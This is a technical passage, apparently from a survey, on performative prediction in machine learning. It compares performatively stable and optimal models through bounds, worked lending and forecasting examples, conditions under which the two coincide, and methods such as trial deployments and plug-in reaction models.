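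When ε is small, this bound is roughly proportional to ε. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, derived a bound that shrinks with the square of ε. They study a loss that accounts for the worst plausible error in the data, but the same reasoning works for an ordinary loss. The stable model's risk is no higher than the loss of θ_PO on the stable model's data. By step 3, that loss exceeds the optimal risk by at most L_zεd. Substituting the bound on d shows that the two risks differ by at most 2(L_zε)²/γ.

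The coin example illustrates how loose these bounds are. If θ can range from 0 to ½, so that every forecast is a valid probability, the constants are γ = 2, L_z = 1 and L_θ = 2. (Only the outcome reacts, so L_z needs to cover only changes in the outcome.) With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable and optimal models are 0.083 apart, and the bound is 0.2. The stable model's extra loss is 0.004. The squared bound on that loss is 0.04, and the first bound is 0.44, which is more than the total loss from forecasting 50% every time.

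If a loss is convex but not strongly convex, the institution can add a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is its starting model. A larger α brings the stable and optimal models of the penalised loss closer together but moves the penalised loss further from the original. By balancing these effects, Perdomo and colleagues obtained a stable model whose extra risk is at most proportional to √ε/(1 − ε), for ε below 1 and a bounded set of models. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces this bound only about tenfold. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) similarly finds that the stable and optimal models of a robust loss are close when the robustness adds enough curvature.

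### A stable model that is the worst possible

Miller and colleagues replied that L_z is often too large for the distance bound to be useful. In their example, every data point z equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −1 and 1. Then

DPR(φ, θ) = ½θ² − 0.75φθ

PR(θ) = −0.25θ².

The performative risk is lowest at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and highest at θ = 0. But the best fit to the data that φ induces is 0.75φ, so retraining shrinks θ by a quarter each round and converges to 0. The table starts from the optimum at θ = 1.

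| Round | Deployed θ | Loss after reaction | Best fit to the resulting data | Loss of that fit on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.250 | 0.750 | −0.281 |
| 2 | 0.750 | −0.141 | 0.563 | −0.158 |
| 3 | 0.563 | −0.079 | 0.422 | −0.089 |
| 4 | 0.422 | −0.044 | 0.316 | −0.050 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but the loss then rises by more than the refit reduced it. The loss in this example is ½(z − θ)² − ½z², so the institution benefits both from an accurate forecast and from a z far from zero. Retraining makes the forecast more accurate but treats z as fixed, when z actually shrinks along with θ.

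The distance bound is 1.5 here, but every permitted model is within 1 of the stable one, so the bound excludes none of them. If θ can range from −R to R, the stable model's extra loss is 0.25R², which grows without limit as R increases.

In this example, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, θ = 0 is optimal as well as stable. The optimum jumps from 0 to the ends of the range as ε passes 0.5, but the extra loss grows gradually and is only 0.01 at ε = 0.51.

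The same thing can happen with an ordinary measure of accuracy. Suppose the feature in the coin example has no effect of its own (μ = 0), ε = 0.75, and θ can range from −½ to ½. The performative risk is then ¼ − ½θ². Retraining again multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so the model converges to a forecast of 50% for everyone, with a loss of 0.25. At θ = ½, the model would predict each outcome with certainty and be right 87.5% of the time, for a loss of 0.125. A forecaster who started there and retrained would make less confident forecasts each round, which would make the outcomes less predictable.

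### When the spread of outcomes reacts

Retraining can converge quickly and still leave a large gap. In Miller and colleagues' example, the quantity being forecast has a fixed mean and a standard deviation of εθ, where θ is the forecast. Retraining reaches the stable forecast in one round for any ε, but that forecast's loss is 1 + ε² times the optimal forecast's, or five times when ε = 2.

Kabra and Patel found an exact formula for a more general case, in which both the mean and the standard deviation change linearly with the forecast. If the mean rises by k and the standard deviation by h for each unit of θ, with k below 1 and h above 0, then

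stable loss = optimal loss × [1 + h²/(1 − k)²].

The table uses h = 0.5.

| Response of the mean, k | Extra loss of the stable forecast |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2,500% |

If only the mean responds to the forecast, there is no gap, but the mean's response changes the size of the gap that the spread causes. When k is close to 1, the mean moves almost as much as the forecast, so the forecaster can move far from the stable point to reduce the spread with little loss of accuracy.

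Miller and colleagues' self-fulfilling example, in which every model is stable, is an extreme case. Because the loss grows in proportion to θ², a model with θ = 10 has a hundred times the loss of one with θ = 1. Retraining changes neither of them, so the final model's loss depends only on where the institution starts. The example is artificial, but Miller and colleagues point out that many real predictions are partly self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a student will do badly in an exam, for instance, the student may be discouraged from studying.

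### How large the gap can be in strategic classification

None of these examples is strategic classification. The first is an abstract construction, and in the others the forecast changes outcomes, whereas applicants in the basic strategic model change only their features. The loan example is strategic, and its gap is modest. The table uses s = 1.25 and several values of ε.

| Sensitivity ε | Stable slope | Optimal slope | Stable loss | Optimal loss | Saving at the optimum |
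|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.231 | 1.214 | 0.0117 | 0.0115 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.156 | 0.143 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.664 | 0.295 | 0.269 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.462 | 0.433 | 0.402 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.309 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 5.3% |

The saving never exceeds about 9% in this example, whatever the values of s and ε. If applicants react very strongly, both models give the feature little weight, and both losses approach 0.78, the loss the bank would have if it ignored the feature.

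The gap can be much larger when some applicants are better at gaming than others. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if the natural feature has a standard deviation of 1 and gaming ability has a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap depends heavily on the correlation between them.

| Correlation | Stable weight | Stable loss | Optimal weight | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.072 | 0.88 | 0.068 |
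| −0.9 | 1.52 | 0.103 | 1.22 | 0.071 |
| −0.99 | 3.13 | 0.780 | 1.55 | 0.037 |

In the last row, the stable loss is 21 times the optimal one. The negative correlation means that people with weaker natural features tend to be better at gaming, so they catch up with the others. At the stable weight, the features people present have a standard deviation of only 0.15. The institution needs a large weight to use such small differences, and the large weight makes people game so much. At the optimal weight, the standard deviation is 0.54, which leaves enough variation for an almost perfect estimate. A correlation of −0.99 is unrealistic, but the example shows that a stable rule can be very bad even when people change only their features.

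### Predictions that match the outcomes they cause

A model whose predictions match what happens is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, studied this kind of match for predictions that influence outcomes but not features. Predictions are indistinguishable from outcomes if a chosen set of statistical tests cannot tell the real outcomes from ones drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. Perdomo proved that an institution can find such predictions efficiently, even if outcomes jump as the prediction changes. The institution runs an online algorithm that keeps its forecasts calibrated, then picks at random among the predictors the algorithm has produced.

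Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, these predictions are performatively stable if the set of tests is suitable. If outcomes occurred with the predicted probabilities, no other predictor could have a lower expected squared loss. The tests ensure that the predictor and each alternative have the same expected losses on the real outcomes as on these hypothetical ones, so no alternative does better on the real outcomes either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* later extended stability guarantees for mixtures to cases where features also change in response.

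Indistinguishable predictions can be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, there are no features, and a forecast p makes the event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between ½ and a number just above it is right on average, because the two forecasts are wrong by about 0.01 in opposite directions. A test that changes continuously with the forecast has nearly the same value at both, so the errors nearly cancel there too. The forecaster therefore passes every such test, to any desired accuracy, with a loss of about 0.25. That is almost the highest loss any forecast can have here, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01.

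Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. This follows if predictive accuracy is the goal, which Perdomo assumes for the sake of argument. But as in the bank-run example, the two best forecasts have the same loss, even though one makes the event happen 1% of the time and the other 99%.

### What decides the size of the gap

The reaction term, which retraining ignores, also helps to explain how large the gap is. At a stable model inside the permitted range, it equals the slope of the performative risk. Let κ be the curvature of the performative risk there, meaning its second derivative. If κ is positive and roughly constant between the two models, then

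distance to the optimum ≈ |reaction term|/κ

extra loss ≈ (reaction term)²/(2κ).

In the original coin example, the reaction term is −0.1 and κ is 1.2, so the formulas give a distance of 0.083 and an extra loss of 0.004. The formulas are exact here because the risk is quadratic. In the loan example with s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5, the reaction term is 0.25 and κ is 2.5. The formulas give a distance of 0.100 and an extra loss of 0.0125, close to the true values of 0.107 and 0.0130. The formulas fail in Miller and colleagues' worst-case example, where the reaction term at the stable point is zero but κ is negative, so the stable point is a maximum of the risk.

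The gap therefore depends on more than how far people move. It is small if their movement hardly affects the loss, or if any departure from the stable model would fit the current data much worse. It is large if a slightly different model would make people much easier to predict while fitting the current data almost as well. Better data or faster computers would not remove the gap, and, as Wang and colleagues note, it does not depend on which algorithm an institution uses to find the stable model.

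There is little evidence about how large the reaction term is in practice. In Perdomo and colleagues' two-feature credit simulation, the stable point was near the optimum when ε was small, which is consistent with their theorem. Miller and colleagues later found that methods seeking the stable model and methods seeking the optimal one differed in accuracy even when applicants barely reacted. The two models should be almost the same when reactions are that weak, so slow convergence may explain much of the difference. Both studies assumed that every applicant follows the same formula, which leaves out the differences in gaming ability that produced the largest gap in Frankel and Kartik's model.

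## When do the two coincide?

A stable model can be exactly optimal, even when applicants react strongly. Several conditions guarantee this, and most can be shown to do so in a few lines from the definitions. None of these conditions is necessary, and small changes to an example often violate them.

### Data that do not react

If every model induces the same data, the decoupled risk DPR(φ, θ) does not depend on φ. The stable and optimal models are then the same, because each is the model with the lowest loss on that data. Ordinary supervised learning also finds this model, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. A bank would be in this position if it used only features that nobody can alter, such as date of birth, and its decisions had no effect on repayment.

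The stable and optimal models also coincide when the data change but every permitted model's loss stays the same. For example, the squared loss of a linear score depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the features and the outcome, so reactions that leave all of these unchanged cannot make the two models differ.

Under any other reaction, the stable and optimal models may differ. In the coin example, the stable model is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). These are equal only when μ or ε is zero.

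### Movement that does not depend on the slope

A stable model inside the permitted range is also optimal if the reaction term of the gradient is zero there and the performative risk is convex. The model term is already zero at such a model, so a zero reaction term makes the whole gradient zero. When the risk is convex, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

This happens in the linear example with free movement up to a distance r, where applicants move the full distance for any positive slope. For positive φ,

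DPR(φ, θ) = ½(s − θ)² + ½r²θ².

The right-hand side does not contain φ, so the reaction term is zero and PR(θ) is the same expression. It is convex, and its derivative is zero at

θ = s/(1 + r²),

which is therefore both stable and optimal. Zrnic and colleagues derived the same formula for the optimum with any number of features. With several features, the data do depend on the model, because applicants move in the direction that raises their score fastest. But a slight turn away from the best direction has almost no effect on the score, so the reaction term is still zero when the model is the one that applicants responded to.

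With s = 1.25 and r = 0.5, the slope is 1 and applicants move by 0.5. The stable model in the original loan example, with a quadratic moving cost and ε = 0.5, had the same slope and movement. A bank using this model would see identical data in both cases, but the model is optimal only in the first. The table compares the bank's losses above noise. In its last column, applicants can again move by at most 0.5, but moving costs 0.9 per unit.

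| Slope θ | Free movement up to 0.5 | Quadratic cost, ε = 0.5 | Cost of 0.9 per unit, up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1813 | 0.1525 | 0.1013 |
| 0.9 | 0.1625 | 0.1433 | 0.0613 |
| 1.0 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 |
| 1.1 | 0.1625 | 0.1943 | 0.1625 |

A slope of 1 is stable in all three columns. With a quadratic cost, the reaction term at this slope is not zero, because a slightly lower slope makes applicants move slightly less. In the last column, it is zero, because small changes in slope leave the movement at 0.5. But at slopes of 0.9 or less, moving is not worth its cost, so no one moves (assuming that indifferent applicants do not move). The risk drops suddenly there, so it is not convex, and the optimal slope is 0.9. The loss at 0.9 is less than half the loss at 1.

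The worst-case example of Miller and colleagues also has a risk that is not convex, although the reaction term at its stable point is zero. Using the constants of the convergence theorem, Miller and colleagues proved that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the data satisfy a condition called mixture dominance. This condition compares the data from any two deployed models with the data from a third model between them. Any fixed model's loss on the third model's data must be no higher than the corresponding weighted average of its losses on the other two models' data.

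A convex performative risk does not guarantee that the stable and optimal points coincide if the reaction term is not zero. *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is θ² + z and the average of z is μθ. The performative risk, θ² + μθ, is convex and lowest at θ = −μ/2. Retraining treats the distribution of z as fixed, so it ignores the reaction term, μ, and chooses θ = 0.

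### No easier data to be had

Another condition concerns how predictable the data are. Let V(θ) be the lowest loss that any permitted model can achieve on the data induced by θ. For a stable model, V(θ_PS) = PR(θ_PS), because it is the best model for its own data. Now suppose that no other model induces data that are easier to predict, so that V(θ) is never below V(θ_PS). Then for every θ,

PR(θ) ≥ V(θ) ≥ V(θ_PS) = PR(θ_PS),

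and the stable model is optimal. The proof does not use convexity or limit how far people move.

Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, states that stable and optimal classifiers coincide in the special case where every induced distribution has the same Bayes error. The Bayes error is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, whether or not the institution permits it. The original loan example shows that this condition needs a qualification. A predictor with a constant term could undo the uniform shift there, so the Bayes error is the same for every slope. Yet the stable and optimal slopes differ, because the bank's score has no constant term. The condition must therefore be that the lowest loss achievable by the permitted models is the same for every induced distribution.

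If the bank does add a constant b to its score, the formula becomes

DPR(φ, θ, b) = ½(s − θ)² + ½(b + εφθ)².

On any induced data, the bank can reduce this to zero by setting θ = s and b = −εφs. V is therefore zero everywhere, so every stable model is optimal. The only stable model has slope s and constant −εs². With s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5, the constant is −0.781, and a bank that starts with the naive model reaches the stable model after one retraining. Applicants still move by 0.625, further than under the stable or the optimal score without a constant.

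This depends on everyone reacting equally. Suppose instead that ε varies between applicants with standard deviation σ, and is uncorrelated with their original features. The constant cancels the average shift but not the differences between people. With the best constant for the data,

DPR(φ, θ) = ½(s − θ)² + ½σ²φ²θ².

This is the original formula for the loan example with σ in place of ε, and the performative risk changes in the same way. Whatever the average of ε, the stable slope is 1.231 and the optimal slope is 1.214 if σ = 0.1, and they are 1.000 and 0.893 if σ = 0.5. So once the bank uses a constant, the two models differ only because people's reactions vary.

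Frankel and Kartik's model violates the condition in the same way. In their numerical example, the lowest squared loss on the data that a weight θ induces is θ²/(1 + θ²), so a smaller weight always produces data that are easier to predict.

The coin example violates the condition because a yes-or-no outcome becomes less variable as its probability moves away from ½. If the outcome were instead a number with the same mean and noise of fixed variance, V would equal that variance for every model, so the stable model μ/(1 − ε) would also be optimal.

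Zhao also gives a test that applies even when another model would lead to data that is easier to classify. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A stable model is optimal if, for every alternative model, the alternative's extra loss on the current data is at least L times the distance the data would move if the bank switched to it. The bank would then lose at least as much from the worse fit as it could gain from the change in the data.

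This test is hard to pass when the bank can make small changes to θ. Near a stable model with a smooth loss, the extra loss grows with the square of the change, while the data usually move in proportion to the change. The possible gain therefore exceeds the extra loss when the change is small enough, even if the actual gain would not.

The stable and optimal classifiers may coincide when a bank has only a few models to choose from. Suppose that in the original loan example, with s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5, the bank permits only slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their losses after applicants react are 0.289, 0.156 and 0.664, so the stable slope of 1 is also optimal among the three, although a slope of 0.893 would be better if it were permitted.

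### Exactly opposed interests

Let m be the applicants' action and L(m, θ) the bank's expected loss. Suppose that applicants always respond to θ with the action that maximises this loss. Then PR(θ) is the highest value of L(m, θ) over all available actions. If θ_PS is stable and m_PS is the response to it, then for every θ,

PR(θ_PS) = L(m_PS, θ_PS) ≤ L(m_PS, θ) ≤ PR(θ).

The first inequality is the definition of stability. The second holds because m_PS cannot cause more loss than the worst action. The stable model is therefore optimal. Game theorists call such a pair a saddle point, because the loss is at its lowest in θ and highest in m.

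In terms of the bank's loss, the logistic regression studied by Zrnic and colleagues is a game of this kind, because applicants respond with the shift that is worst for the bank. The bank's optimal model is also its best reply to that shift, so it is stable. Free movement in the linear example also maximises the bank's loss, because the loss rises with the square of the shift.

Opposed interests do not guarantee that a stable model exists. In the forecasting example with no stable point, the outcome always maximises the squared loss.

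Lending differs from such a game in two ways:

- A creditworthy applicant who gets a loan is better off, and so is the bank. When such an applicant raises a score that was too low, the bank may make fewer mistakes.
- Applicants care about the cost of moving, which is not part of the bank's loss. In the loan example with a quadratic cost, this cost stops them before they do the bank as much harm as they could. A lower slope makes them stop sooner, which is what separates the optimal model from the stable one.

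Zrnic and colleagues likewise say that strategic classification is typically not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

### Every stable model, or only some

Identical interests have a different effect. If people respond to each model with the action that minimises the institution's loss, every optimal model is stable. Let m_PO be the response to an optimal model θ_PO. For any other model θ,

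L(m_PO, θ) ≥ PR(θ) ≥ PR(θ_PO),

so no model does better than θ_PO on the data it induces. But a stable model need not be optimal.

Suppose a college and its students both want a placement test to put each student in the right language class. The test can be written or oral, and students prepare for whichever one the college uses. The written test misplaces 20% of students who prepared for it, and the oral test misplaces 10% of those who prepared for it. Either test misplaces 40% of students who prepared for the other. Both tests are stable, so a college using the written test would see no reason in its data to switch, but only the oral test is optimal.

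The threshold example also shows that some stable models can be optimal when others are not. When everyone reacted, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 was stable, but only 0.7 was optimal. The argument from predictability shows why 0.7 is optimal. Even a bank that knew everyone's original score would misjudge 25% of applicants, and the scores that applicants present contain no additional information. The error rate at 0.7 is 25%, so no other threshold can do better. The argument does not apply to 0.6, where the error rate is 26%, because the bank could make fewer mistakes on the data that other thresholds produce.

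A bank that starts at a threshold of 0.5 and retrains would stop at 0.6 and never reach the optimal threshold. When εβ/γ is below 1, the convergence theorem guarantees that there is only one stable model, so retraining finds the optimal model whenever that model is stable.

### Several institutions

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives conditions under which stability and optimality coincide when several institutions predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast prices and move them by trading on the forecasts. A set of models is stable if each model has the lowest loss on the data that the models jointly induce. The set is optimal if it minimises the institutions' total loss.

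The result requires all of the following:

- Each institution uses a linear model and squared loss.
- The weights in each model are zero or more and add up to 1.
- The models affect the outcome but not the features.
- The average outcome, for given features, falls in proportion to each institution's prediction, by an amount λᵢ per unit for institution i. Each λᵢ is positive, and the noise in the outcome does not react.

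Under these conditions, Piliouras and Yu proved that a set of models is stable if and only if it is optimal. The proof is simplest when no feature is a linear combination of the others, so that each dataset has a single best model. All the institutions face the same data, so they all use the same model in a stable set.

Now suppose institution i changes its model slightly. The change affects its own fit, and it also shifts the outcome that all n institutions are predicting. Because their models are identical, the gradient of the total loss is

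(1 + nλᵢ) × the gradient that institution i uses in retraining.

The stable set therefore satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the total loss. Since that loss is convex and has only one minimum, the stable set is also the only optimal one. Piliouras and Yu state this formula for any set of models. The formula can fail when the models differ, but the proof needs it only where they are the same.

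With one institution, the reaction term is λ times the model term, so the two vanish together. This is why stability and optimality coincide even though the outcome reacts. The proportionality would generally fail if the noise also reacted, or if people changed their features, as loan applicants do. The result therefore does not cover the basic model of strategic classification.

Under the same conditions, an institution that takes the other models as given gains nothing by anticipating its own effect on the outcome. If it does anticipate this effect, its gradient is 1 + λᵢ times the retraining gradient, so it would choose the same model. In other settings the two choices can differ. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes stable equilibria between institutions from Nash equilibria, in which each institution accounts for its own effect on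 the data.

Even when the stable and optimal models coincide, institutions may not reach them by learning. Piliouras and Yu studied institutions that update their weights by exponentiated gradient descent. If the updates are small enough for the given values of λᵢ, the models converge to the stable and optimal set. But for any fixed update size, the models can behave chaotically if the sum of the λᵢ is large enough. This can happen with only two features, and even with a single institution.

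### Close but not equal

A theorem bounds the distance between the stable and optimal points by 2L_zε/γ. This bound is zero only if the data do not react to the classifier (ε = 0) or the loss does not depend on the data (L_z = 0). Otherwise, it only limits how far apart the points can be. Surveys sometimes confuse this closeness with exact coincidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues, for example, cite the theorem when they write that the two points coincide under certain conditions, though they later correctly describe it as showing how well one point approximates the other.

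Weak reactions are neither sufficient nor necessary for the stable and optimal classifiers to coincide exactly. In the loan example without a constant, the stable and optimal slopes are close when ε is small, but they differ for every positive ε. When the model includes a constant and applicants all react equally, the two coincide for every ε. At ε = 4, for instance, applicants move by five standard deviations of the original feature, and retraining still finds the optimal model.

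Approximate results often hold under weaker assumptions. Zhao shows that if changing the model can move the data by at most a distance B, a stable model's loss exceeds the optimum by at most LB. This bound does not require convexity. It could be useful where applicants can change their data only slightly, but it does not limit how much the two models' parameters differ.

Zhao also derives results that assume exact coincidence. If an optimal model is stable, then under mixture dominance and a limit on ε, the downhill direction of the performative risk never points away from that optimum, even when the loss is not strongly convex at every data point. To use these results, an institution would need some reason to believe that its optimal model is stable, and data from a single deployment cannot provide one.

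## How can the performative optimum be found?

Retraining converges to the optimum only if the optimum is stable. Otherwise, the institution has to account for the reaction term, which depends on a distribution map it does not know.

An institution that never changes its model cannot learn from its own data how those data depend on the model. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of Zillow, a website that publishes estimates of house prices. If Zillow's algorithm stays fixed, nobody can separate the effect of its estimates from the prices buyers would have paid anyway. Methods for finding the optimum therefore deploy several models, use outside knowledge of how people react, or both.

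The performative risk can also have several local minima, so a model may do better than all similar models and still be far from the best one.

### When the performative risk is convex

If the performative risk is convex, every local minimum is a global one, so the institution can reach the optimum by a series of small improvements. A convex loss does not guarantee that the performative risk is convex. In the worst-case example of Miller and colleagues, the loss is strongly convex but the performative risk is concave.

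Their convexity theorem from the previous section requires mixture dominance and an ε of at most γ/(2β). Mixture dominance holds, for example, if features shift in proportion to θ and the loss is convex in the features. It fails if the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 then produce outcomes of 1 and 0, so a fixed prediction of 1 has an average squared loss of ½ across the two. A forecast of 0.5, halfway between them, produces an outcome of 0, which gives the same prediction a loss of 1, more than the ½ that mixture dominance allows.

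The limit on ε is easiest to derive with one parameter and smooth functions. Since PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), its second derivative is the sum of three parts:

- The curvature of DPR(φ, θ) in θ is at least γ, by strong convexity.
- The curvature in φ is at least zero, by mixture dominance.
- Twice the mixed derivative is at least −2εβ, because the data move by at most ε per unit of φ and the loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement.

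The total is at least γ − 2εβ. In the worst-case example, γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, so this bound is −0.5. The risk in that example is −0.25θ², whose second derivative is also −0.5, so no weaker limit on ε would work in general.

Miller and colleagues obtained a stronger result for location-scale families, in which the model shifts and stretches a fixed set of data by amounts that are linear in θ. If the loss also curves upwards in the data, the second part of the sum is positive and can outweigh the third. In the earlier example with outcome 1 + εθ and squared loss, the performative risk is (1 + εθ − θ)², whose second derivative, 2(1 − ε)², is never negative. When ε = 2, retraining moves away from the stable point at −1. The performative risk is then (1 + θ)², which is lowest at that same point, so a method that follows the risk downhill would reach it.

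The optimum is also easier to find when some people do not react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share p of the data does not depend on the model, the lower bound on the curvature rises to γ − 2(1 − p)εβ. If p is one half, ε can be twice as large with the same bound. But in the threshold example, even a small share of people who do not react left the bank without a stable threshold.

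### Searching by trial deployments

An institution can search for the optimum without knowing why people react. It deploys slightly different models, measures each one's loss after people have adapted, and moves towards those with lower loss.

Suppose the bank in the loan example, with s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5, has reached the stable slope of 1. No other slope would give a lower loss on its current data. But if the bank deploys a slope of 0.9 for a while and then 1.1, it will measure losses of 0.143 and 0.194. Dividing the difference in loss by 0.2 gives an estimated gradient of 0.255, close to the true value of 0.25, so the bank should lower the slope.

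This also works for accept-or-reject decisions. In the original threshold example, where everyone reacts, a bank with a threshold of 0.60 cannot find a better one on its own data. But if it tries 0.62, its error rate will fall from 0.2600 to 0.2564 once applicants have adapted.

With d parameters, testing each one separately would take many deployments. Miller and colleagues used a method by Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan that changes all the parameters at once. It picks a random direction u of length 1, deploys θ + δu for some small δ, and uses

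(d/δ) × observed loss × u

as a noisy estimate of the gradient. It then takes a step downhill and repeats.

A smaller δ makes the estimate less biased but noisier. In the loan example, suppose individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the bank observes 1,000 applicants under each slope. The estimate from slopes of 0.9 and 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.11. With slopes of 0.99 and 1.01, it is about 1.1, more than four times the gradient.

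If the risk is convex, methods of this kind need roughly d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters. For 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is about a million samples, ignoring constants. Applicants also need time to adapt to each trial model, and some of these models will perform badly. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic list safe exploration among the field's open problems.

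### Modelling the reaction

An institution that knows the general form of the reaction needs far less data. Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage method for the case where each data point is a base point plus a shift μθ, with μ an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the institution deploys n random models, records one data point from each, and estimates μ by least squares. It also collects n base points by deploying θ = 0, which gives nobody a reason to move. In the second stage, which requires no further deployments, it shifts the base points by the estimated μθ for each candidate θ and finds the candidate with the lowest average loss.

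If the risk is strongly convex and the number of features is similar to the number of parameters, this method needs roughly d/Δ samples. In the case above, that is about a thousand instead of a million. But the method requires people to react to each random model, which is much harder to arrange with loan applicants than in a simulation.

In the loan example, two deployments with large samples would be enough to estimate ε. Moving from a slope of 0 to a slope of 1 raises the average feature by 0.5, so ε = 0.5. The bank can then solve θ + 2ε²θ³ = 1.25 and deploy the optimal slope of 0.893. Even a rough estimate would help. A bank that thought ε was 0.4 would choose a slope of 0.964, for a loss of 0.149, compared with 0.143 at the optimum and 0.156 at the stable slope.

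A more serious risk is that the assumed form is wrong. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic study what happens when an institution fits a simplified model of the reaction and then optimises as if that model were true. They proved that the resulting extra risk is at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all θ, between the true performative risk and the performative risk implied by the best-fitting reaction model. More data cannot reduce this error. The statistical error comes from fitting the reaction model to a sample of size n, and for many problems it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

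Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + aθ + bθ², where θ between 0 and 1 is the forecast. The forecaster leaves out the squared term and fits 0.5 + kθ. With forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 and plenty of data, k approaches a + 0.75b. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, then k = 0.325 and the forecaster chooses θ = 0.964, for a squared loss of 0.117. The true optimum, θ = 1, has a loss of 0.100, and the stable forecast, θ = 0.736, has a loss of 0.194. The forecaster therefore gets most of the possible improvement over the stable forecast despite using the wrong model. The theorem's bound is much looser, allowing a loss up to 0.15 above the optimum.

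A model of how people react can also be accurate for most people but not all. In the threshold example where 10% of people do not react, a bank that assumed everyone reacted would choose a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.68, raising its error rate from 0.2536 to 0.2540.

Lin and Zrnic compare their method with a search that assumes nothing about the form of the reaction. The search's error is proportional to n^(−1/(d+1)), which is about 0.28 with 10 parameters and a million samples, while 1/√n is 0.001. The constants in the two rates differ, but when data are limited, a simplified model can clearly have a smaller error despite its bias.

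### Getting more from each deployment

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns the value of each by trying it. Applied directly here, it would record only the loss of each deployed model. But the institution also sees the resulting data, so it can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe a method, developed with Meena Jagadeesan, that uses this information to rule out models without deploying them.

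In the original coin example, with μ = ε = 0.2 and θ between 0 and ½, a single deployment is enough to rule out some models. Suppose the forecaster deploys θ = 0.2 and has a loss of 0.1940. On the same data, θ = 0.5 would have a loss of 0.2600. Deploying θ = 0.5 would change the data, but with L_z = 1 this could lower its loss by at most ε × 0.3 = 0.06, to 0.2000, which is still above 0.1940, so it cannot be optimal. The same calculation rules out every model below 0.08 or above 0.48. An algorithm that knew only the loss of 0.1940 could not yet rule out any model.

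The method needs an upper limit on how strongly people react, but the risk need not be convex. Its guarantee bounds regret, the total extra loss over all T deployments, including the trials. When people barely react, regret grows roughly as √T, however many parameters there are. When people react strongly and there are many parameters, the bound grows almost in proportion to T, so it guarantees only very slow improvement in the average deployment. For location families, a different algorithm achieves √T growth however strongly people react.

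Performative gradient descent, the method of Izzo and colleagues, estimates the reaction term directly. It assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution, and uses past deployments to estimate how the distribution's parameters change with θ. In the loan example, a bank at a slope of 1 would find that the average feature rises by 0.5 per unit of slope. It could also calculate from its data that raising everyone's feature slightly would increase the loss at a rate of 0.5. The reaction term is the product of these two rates, 0.25. This is the whole gradient, because the model term is zero at the stable slope.

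Later methods relax the assumption about the distribution. Fybish and Susnjak describe one that treats the new data as a transformation of base data, as in the loan calculation, and say that it estimates the gradient better and more efficiently. Hamaguchi and colleagues extended the gradient approach to more kinds of distributions and losses, and their method outperformed existing ones in their experiments.

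The trust-region method of Du and colleagues doesn't need a model of how people react. At each step it approximates the risk, uses that approximation only near the current classifier, and checks proposed changes to avoid unreliable updates. Because the institution knows its own loss function, the method only has to learn the effect of the changing data, whereas ordinary trust-region methods would treat the whole performative risk as unknown.

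### A comparison on the credit simulator

Miller and colleagues compared four methods on the credit simulator used in earlier research. The two-stage method and the random-direction search are designed to find the optimum, while greedy and lazy deployment are designed to find a stable point. They ran each method 50 times with ε = 0.0001, where their theorem guarantees that the risk is convex, and 50 times with ε = 100, where it does not. They plotted the accuracies but gave no exact figures.

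| Method | Result with ε = 0.0001 | Result with ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Significantly more accurate than greedy and lazy; converged within a few thousand samples | Only slightly less accurate than at the lower ε |
| Random-direction search | Also significantly more accurate than greedy and lazy; still converging after a million samples | No useful accuracy, despite extensive tuning |
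| Greedy and lazy deployment | Less accurate than both | Little improvement after 10,000 samples |

Miller and colleagues took the results at the lower ε as further evidence that stable points are much worse than optimal ones. But they limited the length of the parameter vector to 10, so with ε = 0.0001 no applicant could move a feature by more than a thousandth of its standard deviation. With reactions this weak, slow convergence is a more likely explanation for the results.

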